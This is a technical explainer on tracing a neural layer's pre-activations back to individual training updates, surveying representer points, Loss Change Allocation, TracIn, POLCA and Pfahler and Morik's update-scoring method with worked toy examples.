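# Tracing a neural layer's pre-activations to the updates made in training

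## Pre-activations, training updates and the sum that connects them

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, most of them in weight matrices. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps until the function does something useful. Each final weight matrix is therefore the starting matrix plus all the changes made to it in training. When the trained network multiplies a vector by that matrix, the result is a sum of one part from the starting weights and one part from each change. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use this sum to trace a network's internal activity back to the training steps it came from.

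### What a layer computes

Each layer of a neural network multiplies an input vector f by a weight matrix W, then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result. The product Wf is the *pre-activation*, and the output of the nonlinear function is the *activation*, which becomes the next layer's input. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of MIT's introductory course notes, shows that without a nonlinear function, the matrices of successive layers would multiply together into a single matrix, so the stack could do no more than one layer. Most layers also add a constant vector, the bias, to Wf. The formulas below leave it out because it can be treated as an extra column of W that always multiplies the number 1.

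*Representation* is a looser word for the vector that a layer computes for a given input, before or after the nonlinear function. An image classifier has a different representation of the same photograph at every layer. The last layer's pre-activation consists of the *logits*, one score for each possible answer. The possible answers are image classes for an image classifier and tokens (words and word fragments) for a language model. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

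Training needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient, and the *learning rate*, η, scales the step. Back-propagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through the layers.

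In practice, each step uses a *mini-batch* of examples, usually between 10 and 1,000 according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training data. In Google's example, 1,000 training examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. Ten epochs would change each weight matrix 200 times, and each example would contribute to ten of those changes.

### The sum

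Number the steps from 1 to n. Write W₀ for the starting weights and Wₜ for the weights after step t. The *training update* at step t is just the difference that the step made:

Δₜ = Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁

Now add up all the updates. W₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other matrix between the first and the last, so they all cancel. That leaves the final weights W minus the starting weights, or

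W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

The proof doesn't use gradients, so the sum holds for any *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into a change of weights. It would hold even if the changes were random. In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2022) define an update as this before-and-after difference so that they can cover optimisers that do not follow the plain gradient.

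Their version of the formula omits W₀, which is correct only if the weights start at zero or the initialisation counts as an update. Real networks start from random weights, which the MIT notes recommend because identical starting values would often keep the weights from moving in useful directions. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) keeps the starting weights as a separate term, which is safer because W₀ also affects the output.

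Multiplying both sides by the layer's input f gives the split of the pre-activation:

Wf = W₀f + Δ₁f + Δ₂f + … + Δₙf

Each Δₜf is the *contribution* of update t, a vector with the same number of entries as the pre-activation. A toy layer with two inputs, two outputs and two training steps illustrates the arithmetic.

| Part | First row of the matrix | Second row | Result for f = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
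| Starting weights W₀ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Update Δ₁ | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Update Δ₂ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Final weights W | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |

The second output starts at 1, and the two updates contribute −1.5 and +2, bringing it to 1.5. The +2 contribution is larger than the final value. Contributions can cancel, so others may mostly offset a large one. With thousands of updates, the list is too long to read directly, so researchers rank the contributions by a score, usually each one's dot product or cosine similarity with the whole pre-activation.

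The toy layer also shows why the split stops at the pre-activation. Applying ReLU separately to the three parts of the second output gives 1, 0 and 2, which add up to 3. The network instead applies ReLU to their total, which gives 1.5. Applying a nonlinear function to each part and adding the results generally doesn't give the same answer as applying it to the total, so the split has to start afresh at the next layer.

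The formula above simplifies training by fixing the layer's input f at its value in the finished network and applying every update, early or late, to that one vector. In a middle layer, f also changes during training because all the layers below it change, so the same photograph would have reached this layer as a different vector early on. Because the formula holds f fixed, it is a *layer-wise decomposition*. The sum is still exact, but Δₜf is the effect of the update at step t on the final input, not the change in the layer's output at that step.

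### What one training example adds to a matrix

So far Δₜ could be any matrix. Gradient descent produces matrices of a very particular kind.

For a single training example, let x be the layer's input. The weight in row j and column k of W multiplies the k-th entry of x and adds the product to the j-th pre-activation. A small change in that weight therefore changes the loss only through the j-th pre-activation, in proportion to the k-th entry of x. So the gradient for the weight is the gradient for the j-th pre-activation times the k-th entry of x. The whole gradient matrix is therefore an outer product, which is a multiplication table with the gradients for the pre-activations down the side and the entries of x along the top.

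Gradient descent multiplies this table by minus the learning rate. Irie and colleagues fold that factor into the side column and call the result the *error signal*, e: minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's pre-activation. The update from one example is then

Δ = e xᵀ

where xᵀ is x written as a row. Both updates in the toy layer have this form. The first is the error signal (0.5, −0.5) times the input (1, 2), and the second is (0, 1) times (2, 0).

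Such a matrix has *rank one*, meaning that every row is a multiple of x and every column is a multiple of e. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, and a plain gradient step on one example can change all of them, but 8,192 numbers are enough to specify the change. For any later input f, the update can only move the pre-activation forwards or backwards along e, by an amount that depends on how well f matches x.

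At the last layer, with softmax and the logarithmic loss, the gradient for each logit is the probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to study language-model gradients. For example, if a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying these by a learning rate of 0.1 and reversing the signs gives the error signal, (0.08, −0.07, −0.01). It raises the correct logit and lowers the other two, mostly that of the second class, which the network had wrongly ranked first. If the network had given the correct class a probability of 0.99, no entry would exceed 0.001 in size. Other things being equal, this layer therefore changes much more when the network is wrong than when it is right.

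For earlier layers, back-propagation carries the gradient backwards through the current weights of the layers above and the slopes of their nonlinear functions. Because those weights change during training, the same photograph gives a different error signal at step 10 than at step 10,000. The layer's input x usually differs too, except at the first layer, where x is the photograph itself.

The gradient of a mini-batch is the sum of the gradients of its examples (or their average, which only rescales it). The update is therefore a sum of outer products, one per example, and its rank is at most the number of examples. In a language model, each token passes through the layer as a separate input, so the outer products must be counted per token instead. Katz and colleagues prove that a text of n tokens gives a gradient of rank n or lower. If a training batch has more tokens than the weight matrix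 has rows or columns, its gradient may not have low rank, though it is still a sum of outer products.

Irie and colleagues substitute these products into the sum of updates. The trained matrix then equals its starting value plus one outer product for every input that passed through the layer in training. For a simple network, the number of outer products is the batch size times the number of steps. In the Google example, ten epochs produce 10,000 of them.

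### What optimisers change

The outer-product form belongs to the plain gradient step, and most large networks train with something more elaborate.

*Momentum* replaces the current gradient with a running total of recent gradients in which older ones fade away. *Adam*, long the default optimiser, keeps a similar running average and also divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. *Weight decay* shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at each step. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the momentum matrix with an approximation of the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, which makes the update about equally strong in all its directions; *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) sets out the rule. *DGA-Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek open-weight models have all adopted Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that Muon handles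 only the weight matrices of the hidden layers, while AdamW, a version of Adam with its own form of weight decay, handles the remaining parameters.

The sum of updates still holds with momentum, Adam or Muon, because it needs only the weights before and after each step. But these methods weaken the link between an update and the examples in its mini-batch. With momentum at the common setting of 0.9 and roughly steady gradients, only about a tenth of each step comes from the current batch, and the rest comes from earlier ones. Adam's division and Muon's orthogonalisation act on the combined gradient, so the update no longer splits neatly into one outer product per example.

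Weight decay leaves a choice about what to count as each step's contribution. The definition above includes the shrinkage at step t in Δₜ, because it is part of Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁, even though it doesn't depend on the examples at that step. One could instead count only the gradient part of each update, and scale both that part and W₀ down by all the shrinkage that followed. Both sums give the same final matrix, but they assign different amounts to the early steps, so a claim about how much early training contributed can depend on which sum the researcher used.

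### Which moments of training built this activation?

The split is meant to answer the question Pfahler and Morik phrase as "Why did the model *learn* to compute this output?" They contrast this with the more familiar question of how the finished model computes it.

Most of the familiar methods work on the input. A saliency map, for instance, is a heatmap showing which pixels of an image the output is most sensitive to, and similar methods score the words of a text. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call this feature attribution and distinguish it from data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as single neurons.

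A single layer's pre-activation can be split exactly, either by input or by training. In the toy example it was (2.5, 1.5). In the split by input, the first input number accounts for (1.5, 1.5) and the second for (1, 0). In the split by training, the starting weights account for (1, 1) and the two updates for (1.5, −1.5) and (0, 2). Both splits have the same total, but neither can be worked out from the other. A heatmap may show that a classifier relied on the wheels of a truck, but it can't show whether the weights that respond to wheels were learned in the first epoch or the last, or whether pictures of cars contributed to them.

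Of the three categories, data attribution is the most similar to tracing pre-activations to updates, since updates come from data. But data attribution traces behavior to training examples rather than to updates. Each update depends on a particular batch and the state of the network at that point in training, and one example takes part in many updates. Data attribution also usually explains the network's final output or loss, while tracing to updates explains a vector at any layer.

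Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, write down the same sum of updates but choose not to use it, because each update depends on the weights left by all the earlier ones, which makes it hard to tell from the sum which change mattered most. The same problem arises in the toy layer. Deleting Δ₁ from the table leaves W₀ + Δ₂, but a network that had skipped step 1 would have started step 2 with different weights and so, in general, a different error signal. Its second update would then not have been Δ₂. The sum gives the exact contribution of each update to an activation, but to find which updates caused the activation, we would need to know how training would have gone without them.

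## Tracing predictions and losses to training, 2018 to 2020

Researchers had traced two simpler quantities, a network's final scores and its loss, back to training before anyone split a hidden layer's pre-activation by update. Representer points (2018) split a prediction by training example. Loss Change Allocation (2019) splits the fall in training loss by parameter and step. TracIn (2020) credits each training example with the changes in another example's loss that occurred when the network trained on the first.

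### A prediction as a sum over training examples

In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove that, under one condition, the last layer's logits are a weighted sum over the training examples. Writing weights as a sum of training inputs goes back to a 1964 analysis of the perceptron, an early neural network. However, Yeh and colleagues derive their sum from the point where training ends, not from the steps that led there.

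Suppose that training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights in the last layer. (This is L2 regularisation, which keeps the weights small.) Let xᵢ be the last layer's input for training example i, and gᵢ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the logits. The example's gradient for the weight matrix is then the outer product gᵢxᵢᵀ, and the penalty's gradient is 2λW. At a *stationary point* the total gradient is zero, so the two parts cancel:

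(1/n)(g₁x₁ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ) + 2λW = 0

Solving for W and multiplying by the last layer's input f for a new example gives

Wf = α₁(x₁·f) + … + αₙ(xₙ·f), where αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

Each term is a *representer value*, a vector with one entry per class. It is large when the network represents the two examples similarly (xᵢ·f is large) and still makes a large error on the training example (αᵢ is large). If the finished network gives a training image the probabilities from the earlier example (0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with the first class correct), the image's α is proportional to (0.8, −0.7, −0.1), so the image raises the first class's score for similar images and lowers the second's. Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class when its representer value for that class is positive, and inhibitory when it is negative.

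Neither the starting weights nor the order of training appears in this sum. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and at a stationary point the pull from the network's remaining errors exactly balances it. An example that the network fits perfectly by the end therefore gets a value of zero, even if it changed the weights a lot during training.

If training stops before a stationary point, some gradient G is left over, and the same algebra gives

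W = α₁x₁ᵀ + … + αₙxₙᵀ + G / (2λ)

The last term is not attributed to any training example, and a small λ magnifies it. Yeh and colleagues used λ = 0.001 in a check on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the formula is undefined.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the last layer after ordinary training, with an optimiser precise enough to reach a stationary point. For a network that someone else has already trained, they fit a penalised last layer to reproduce the original outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the real ones. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) object in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that the result is a different model, so its values may be unfaithful to the original.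 The weights α also change meaning, because the new layer learns from the old network's outputs instead of the labels. They measure how far the copy's outputs are from the original's, not the original's error on its training data.

The method can still be useful. A network trained on animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each showed an antelope, but its label named another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues suggest that training on these labels led the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside something larger.

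*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) later removed the need for a stationary point. Its *tracking representers* compute an example's weight by summing its error signals, each divided by the batch size, over every step that used it. If the layers below stayed fixed and training used plain gradient descent without a penalty, this sum plus W₀f would equal the last layer's pre-activation at any moment in training.

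To compare the two kinds of weight, Tsai and colleagues removed the training examples that each method ranked as most harmful to a prediction, retrained, and measured how much the prediction score rose. With the same measure of similarity between examples throughout, the tracked weights scored 3.52 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the stationary-point weights scored 1.88. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 3.26 and 2.27. These were small networks choosing between two classes, but the result is consistent with the algebra. Gradients shrink as training converges, so summing them during training keeps information that is lost by the end.

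### The loss as a sum over parameters and steps

Loss Change Allocation, or LCA, follows the whole course of training. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, split the change in loss on the full training set among the network's parameters at every step. Write θ for the list of all parameters, θ₀ for their starting values and θ_T for their values after the last step, T. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

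L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ)·dθ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the integral runs along the path that the parameters took in training. It works like adding up slope times distance on a walk to get the total change in height. For a single short step, the integral is roughly a dot product, which is itself a sum with one term per parameter:

L(θₜ) − L(θₜ₋₁) ≈ Σᵢ (slope of L in parameter i) × (change in parameter i at step t)

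Each term is one parameter's LCA at one step. Lan and colleagues say that a parameter "helps" when its LCA is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and "hurts" when its LCA is positive.

Any path between the same two points gives the same total change in loss, but the split among parameters depends on the path. Suppose the loss is θ₁ times θ₂, and both parameters go from 0 to 1. If θ₁ moves first, the loss stays at zero until θ₂ moves, so θ₂ gets all the credit for the change. The reverse order gives all the credit to θ₁, and a straight line gives each parameter half. LCA uses the path that training took, with a straight line inside each step.

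Parameters can hurt because mini-batches give noisy gradients, momentum carries parameters past the bottom of a valley, and the slope changes during the step. If a step used the full training set's gradient and no momentum, every term in the approximation would be minus the learning rate times a squared slope, which is never positive.

That last effect is large enough to make the simple approximation badly inaccurate, so Lan and colleagues replace the slope at the start of each step with a weighted average of the slopes at the start, middle and end (Simpson's rule), and subdivide the step further where necessary. The table gives their results for four networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on mini-batches) with momentum.

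| Network and data | Parameters helping at an average step | Overstatement of the total fall in loss, simple approximation | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 57.8% | 171% | 0.001% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 54.0% | 275% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 1,190% | 0.03% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 1,372% | 0.14% |

At a typical step, nearly half the parameters moved in a direction that raised the loss, and which parameters did so changed from step to step. Uber's *Introducing LCA* (2019), a plain-language account by the same researchers, reports that the most reliable parameters in the ResNet lowered the loss at 53 percent of steps and the least reliable at 48 percent. Much of this comes from weights oscillating across a minimum, which alternately lowers and raises the loss. The average ResNet weight reversed direction about every seven steps. The network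 still learned because the average parameter's contribution to the change in loss was slightly negative.

Adding up LCA over a whole layer removes most of the noise. Surprisingly, in all ten ResNet runs, the first and last layers raised the loss when their LCA was summed over the whole of training. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was lagging behind the others. Momentum of 0.9 makes each update rely on gradients that are on average nine steps old, so they reduced the momentum of the last layer alone. As its lag fell from nine steps to zero, the layer's total effect shifted almost linearly from raising the loss to lowering it, while neighbouring layers began to raise it. In the two MNIST networks in the table, however, every layer lowered the loss.

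Freezing a layer that raised the loss during training did not always lower the final loss. Freezing the ResNet's last layer at its random starting weights did lower it, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss less. In AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss during training, yet freezing it made the final loss worse. LCA had allocated the loss correctly in all three cases, but it couldn't predict how the other layers would train if one was frozen. Deleting an update from the toy layer raises the same difficulty.

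LCA also shows the exact steps at which each layer learns. For each layer of the fully connected network and each digit, Lan and colleagues picked the 20 steps with the sharpest local peaks in learning. On average, all three layers peaked together at 9.4 steps per digit, against 0.4 when they shifted each layer's record by up to two steps at random. Layers therefore often improved on the same digit at exactly the same step. This level of detail requires computing a gradient over the entire training set at every step, which took 18 to 20 seconds on one graphics processor for the ResNet, a network of only 273,000 parameters.

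### Learning along directions, one example at a time

A single parameter is an awkward unit, because anything a network learns usually involves many parameters moving together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extend LCA in a method they call POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). They replace single parameters with directions in weight space, and the loss on the whole dataset with the loss on each example. For a direction b and an example x, the main term at step t is

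(b·∇L(x; θₜ₋₁)) × (b·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁))

or the slope of that example's loss along b times the distance moved along b. They then add an estimate of the effect of curvature. The directions come from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. At a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), they take the direction of strongest curvature that is perpendicular to those already chosen. Finally, they group examples whose losses fall at similar times along the same direction.

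Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 9 million parameters. It learned to add three-digit numbers, which sometimes requires carrying a 1 to the next column. Ordinary loss curves for individual output digits didn't reveal carrying as a separate skill, since only 51 percent of digits in the best group found from them involved a carry. In the best group found with POLCA, 97 percent did. The researchers also counted the groups that showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. This happened in 36 percent of the groups found with POLCA and in none of those found from ordinary loss curves.

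A per-example version of LCA did worse than POLCA, with 79 percent carries in its best group and late changes in 2 percent of its groups. But it used only the 50 parameters with the largest final values, so this wasn't a full test of LCA. For finding late changes, the choice of directions mattered more than the curvature term. POLCA found them in 31 percent of groups without that term, but in only 3 percent with random directions. Random directions still gave a group with 90 percent carries, so finding the skill didn't depend on the Hessian, though finding the late changes did.

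In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers refined these labels by hand, so they are weaker evidence than the carries, which follow from the arithmetic. Larger models would need directions that take less compute to find, and probably fewer checkpoints.

### One example's effect on another's loss

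LCA finds which parameters changed the loss, but not which training examples moved them. That is the purpose of TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues (later papers often cite it as Pruthi et al., after the first author's surname). They begin with an idealised case in which every step uses one training example. Choose a training example z and a test example z′. Every time training uses z, record how much the loss on z′ falls:

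ideal influence of z on z′ = sum over steps t that used z of [ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z′) − ℓ(θₜ, z′)]

Here ℓ(θ, z′) is the loss on z′ with parameters θ. Summing this quantity over all training examples counts every step once. The intermediate losses cancel, as the intermediate matrices did in the sum of updates, so the sum is exactly the fall in the loss on z′ over the whole of training. Training examples for which the quantity is positive are called *proponents* of z′, and those for which it is negative are called *opponents*.

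In practice this would require choosing every test example before training starts. It also can't divide the effect of a mini-batch among its members. A first-order expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope over one small step, solves both problems:

ℓ(θₜ, z′) ≈ ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z′) + ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z′)·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

With plain gradient descent on z, the change in the parameters is −η∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z). Substituting it gives

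ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z′) − ℓ(θₜ, z′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z′)·∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z)

So training on z lowers the loss on z′ when their gradients point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposite ones. In a mini-batch of b examples, each example gets its own dot product divided by b.

Storing the parameters at every step would still be too expensive. The practical version, TracInCP, uses k checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θ at checkpoint i, z)·∇ℓ(θ at checkpoint i, z′)

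This assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example once and the learning rate stays constant, and that the gradients at a checkpoint approximate those at the step when the example is used.

For a single fully connected layer, both gradients are outer products, gxᵀ and g′x′ᵀ, so their dot product is (g·g′)(x·x′). Two examples therefore influence each other through the layer when their inputs to it are similar and their gradients at its output agree. A representer value also multiplies an error by the similarity of two inputs, but both come from the finished network.

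On MNIST, the first-order estimate of the change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. The correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large, however, and Lan and colleagues found that first-order estimates consistently overstate the fall in loss. The evidence therefore supports the ranking of examples better than the size of their scores. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, and using more checkpoints improved the match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make TracInCP less accurate.

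Garima and colleagues mainly tested TracIn by using it to find wrong labels. They changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a network, and ranked the training examples by their influence on themselves. The first fifth of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 percent for representer points and for influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of removing an example. To measure an example's influence on itself, TracIn takes the dot product of its gradient with itself, which is the squared length of that gradient. The test therefore shows that mislabelled examples have large gradients during training, but provides little evidence about whether TracIn can link one example to another.

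The retraining test by Tsai and colleagues gives more direct evidence about that link. On CIFAR-10, TracInCP scored 2.84, well above representer points (1.65) and about the same as influence functions (3.02). Other researchers later tested gradient similarity against a known cause.

Even a perfect TracIn score would not measure the counterfactual effect of removing an example from training. If the training data contain two copies of a photograph, deleting one may change almost nothing, because the model still trains on the other. TracIn credits both copies. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the copies did lower the loss together. It helps explain the training run that took place, but it is a drawback when predicting what a different run would have produced.

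### The missing account of intermediate layers

None of the three methods could take the vector that a middle layer computes for a photograph and split it by training step. Yeh and colleagues came closest to splitting the vector. They note that their theorem also applies to a hidden ReLU layer if one treats the network up to that layer as complete and refits the layer with a penalty. That would split a hidden pre-activation by training example, but it would not show when each example mattered.

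LCA and TracIn trace effects through training, but neither gives the vector that an update adds to a layer's pre-activations. Summing LCA over a middle layer's weights at step 500 shows how much that layer's update changed the loss, but not what the step added to the layer's response to a particular photograph. TracIn can use the gradients of any layer, but its result is still a single number for the loss on z′ or, in a variant of the method, the prediction score for z′.

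Restricting the analysis to the last layer also measurably worsens the results. When Tsai and colleagues replaced last-layer similarity with a similarity based on the gradients of all layers, their retraining score rose from 2.26 to 3.26 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.34 to 2.08 on a set of toxic comments. Pfahler and Morik distinguished their method from that of Yeh and colleagues, which split pre-activations by training data instead of by the training process, and from that of Garima and colleagues, which explained only the network's final decision.

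## Scoring each update's part in a layer's pre-activation: the 2021 method

In September 2021, Pfahler and Morik released a method that splits the pre-activation of any layer, including the middle ones, into contributions from individual training updates. It starts from the sum Wf = W₀f + Δ₁f + … + Δₙf and scores each contribution by how closely it agrees with the total. The scores can be used to rank training examples or, when training uses mini-batches, to compare whole classes.

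### Dot product and cosine

The *dot-product score* of the update at step t is the dot product of its contribution with the whole pre-activation:

γₜ = (Δₜf)·(Wf)

The *cosine score* divides this by the lengths of the two vectors (written ‖ ‖), which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine score = γₜ / (‖Δₜf‖ × ‖Wf‖)

The cosine score is 1 when the contribution points the same way as the pre-activation, 0 when the two are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

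Suppose a layer has two outputs and receives the input f = (1, 2). The starting weights contribute (0.1, 0.2) to the pre-activation, and three updates contribute (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The pre-activation is the sum of these contributions, (1.1, 2.2).

| Part | Contribution | Length | Dot-product score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
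| Update 1 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| Update 2 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Update 3 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.89 |
| Total | (1.1, 2.2) | 2.46 | 6.05 | no meaningful total |

The dot-product scores add up to 6.05, which is also the squared length of the pre-activation, 1.1² + 2.2². That is no coincidence. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

(W₀f)·(Wf) + γ₁ + … + γₙ = (W₀f + Δ₁f + … + Δₙf)·(Wf) = (Wf)·(Wf) = ‖Wf‖²

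Dividing each score by this total therefore gives each part's share of the pre-activation. But the proof needs the starting weights. Leave them out, as Pfahler and Morik's formula does, and the scores of the updates add up to

γ₁ + … + γₙ = ‖Wf‖² − (W₀f)·(Wf)

In the example this total is 5.5, not 6.05. The two totals are equal only if W₀f is zero or perpendicular to the pre-activation.

The missing term, W₀f, can be large. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) explains that engineers choose the size of the random starting weights so that W₀f neither grows nor shrinks as layers get wider. One common set of scaling rules also keeps the first update's effect on the output from growing or shrinking with width. So there is no general reason for W₀f to become negligible in a big network.

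Cosine scores have no such total. They could all be close to 1, or nearly all close to 0, whatever the length of the pre-activation.

The two scores also rank the parts differently. The starting weights rank first by cosine, which ignores length, because their contribution (0.1, 0.2) points in the same direction as the pre-activation (1.1, 2.2). They rank last by dot product because that contribution is only about a tenth as long as the pre-activation. Updates 1 and 3 tie by dot product, which depends on length times alignment, because update 1 is twice as long and update 3 is twice as well aligned. Dividing γₜ by ‖Wf‖ gives the distance that the contribution covers along the direction of the pre-activation.

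A negative score means that the contribution points against the final pre-activation and that the other parts outweighed it. The update wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both scores compare a contribution with what the layer ended up computing, which may itself be wrong. If the network misreads a photograph of a deer as a horse, the updates with high positive scores are those that pushed toward the misreading. Negative scores therefore differ from TracIn's opponents, which are training examples that raised the loss.

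Since the yardstick is the final vector, an update's score also depends on all the other updates. Add a fourth update to the example, contributing (−1, 0). The pre-activation becomes (0.1, 2.2). The fourth update scores −0.1, and the score of update 1 falls from 2.2 to 0.2, though its contribution is still (2, 0). Writing out the pre-activation inside the dot product shows why:

γₜ = ‖Δₜf‖² + (Δₜf)·(W₀f) + the dot products of Δₜf with every other contribution

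An update therefore scores high if it is large or if it resembles many of the others. If a layer responds to all photographs with some large shared pattern, updates that strengthen this pattern will score high for every photograph, including those unrelated to the training examples that produced the updates.

Cosine scores are also hard to compare between layers of different widths. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. That is 0.7 in the two-dimensional example and 0.04 in a layer with 512 outputs, so a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable in the example but far above the chance level in the wider layer. With a single output, the cosine can only be 1, 0 or −1, so it carries almost no information.

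Both scores depend on the scale that training happened to give each neuron. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. If the second neuron in the example is rescaled this way, the pre-activation becomes (1.1, 22) and update 3 contributes (0, 10). Update 3 then scores 220 and update 1 scores 2.2, although they tied before the rescaling.

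### Ranking training examples

The first version of the method is for training on one example at a time, so that each update has one example to credit. Pfahler and Morik's Algorithm 1 finds the most influential examples for a given input roughly as follows:

1. Train the network, and keep a record of each layer's update at each step and of the example that produced it.
2. Run the new input through the finished network. This gives the input f and the pre-activation Wf at each layer.
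3. At the chosen layer, multiply every recorded update by f to get its contribution, and score the contribution against Wf.
4. Sort the updates by score and look up the examples behind the highest ones.

Each layer gets its own ranking, so a photograph of a truck might share its top examples with other pictures of the same colours at a low layer and with other trucks at a high layer. Pfahler and Morik propose this as a way to explain a representation by showing the training pictures that did most to form it. The record takes up a lot of storage because each update is a full-sized matrix. Pfahler's doctoral dissertation, *Some representation learning tasks and the inspection of their models* (2022), proposes two methods of tracking training and shows how to build them into existing deep-learning software.

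An example that training uses in ten epochs has ten entries in the ranking. To score the example as a whole, one can add up its dot-product scores, since the dot product of the summed contribution is the sum of the dot products. Adding or averaging its cosine scores would be wrong. If updates 1 and 2 in the table came from the same photograph in two different epochs, their joint contribution would be (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). Its dot-product score would be 2.2 + 1.1 = 3.3. Its cosine score would be 0.95, more than twice that of either update alone and higher than that of update 3, the best single update by cosine. The joint score is so high because the first update overshot on one output and the second corrected it.

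Crediting one example for an update also requires an optimiser that uses only the current gradient. With momentum, the example used at step t would get credit for a change that came mostly from earlier gradients.

### One class per mini-batch

Few people train large networks one example at a time. With a mini-batch of 128 photographs from ten classes, the difference between a layer's weights before and after the step is a single matrix, which doesn't show how much of the change came from each class.

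Pfahler and Morik compute the loss for each mini-batch only on examples of a single class, so the whole update can be credited to that class. The method then no longer identifies individual examples, but it can add up the truck batches' contributions to a layer's response and compare the total with that for frogs. With dot-product scores, the class totals and the starting weights' contribution again add up to ‖Wf‖².

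This version explains a network trained in an unusual way, with only one class in each mini-batch, and this affects the scores. At the last layer, the error signal for a photograph of a truck is positive for the truck logit and negative for every other logit. In a mixed batch, photographs of other classes push the truck logit down, so much of the effect cancels within the step. In an all-truck batch, nothing offsets the upward push. If the layer's inputs come out of a ReLU, their entries are never negative, so neither is x·f. A plain gradient step on trucks then can't lower the truck logit for any input, and will usually raise it, even for a photograph of a frog. The frog batches have to lower it again. We should therefore expect large contributions from different classes that cancel between steps, and negative scores for many of the classes an image doesn't belong to.

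Momentum causes more trouble here than with mixed batches because, if the classes alternate at random, most of what a truck batch's step carries over from earlier gradients comes from other classes. A cleaner method is to split the running average of gradients. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this for AdamW. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, and ignoring a correction that matters only early in training, a gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the step that computed it, 0.09 in the next step, 0.081 in the one after, and so on. The formula assigns each of these portions to the example it came from and divides it by the same quantity that Adam used for the combined gradient. The portions still add up exactly, although the divisor depends on all the examples together and the results are no longer simple outer products. The examples can then stay in ordinary mixed batches, but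 this requires computing a separate gradient for each one.

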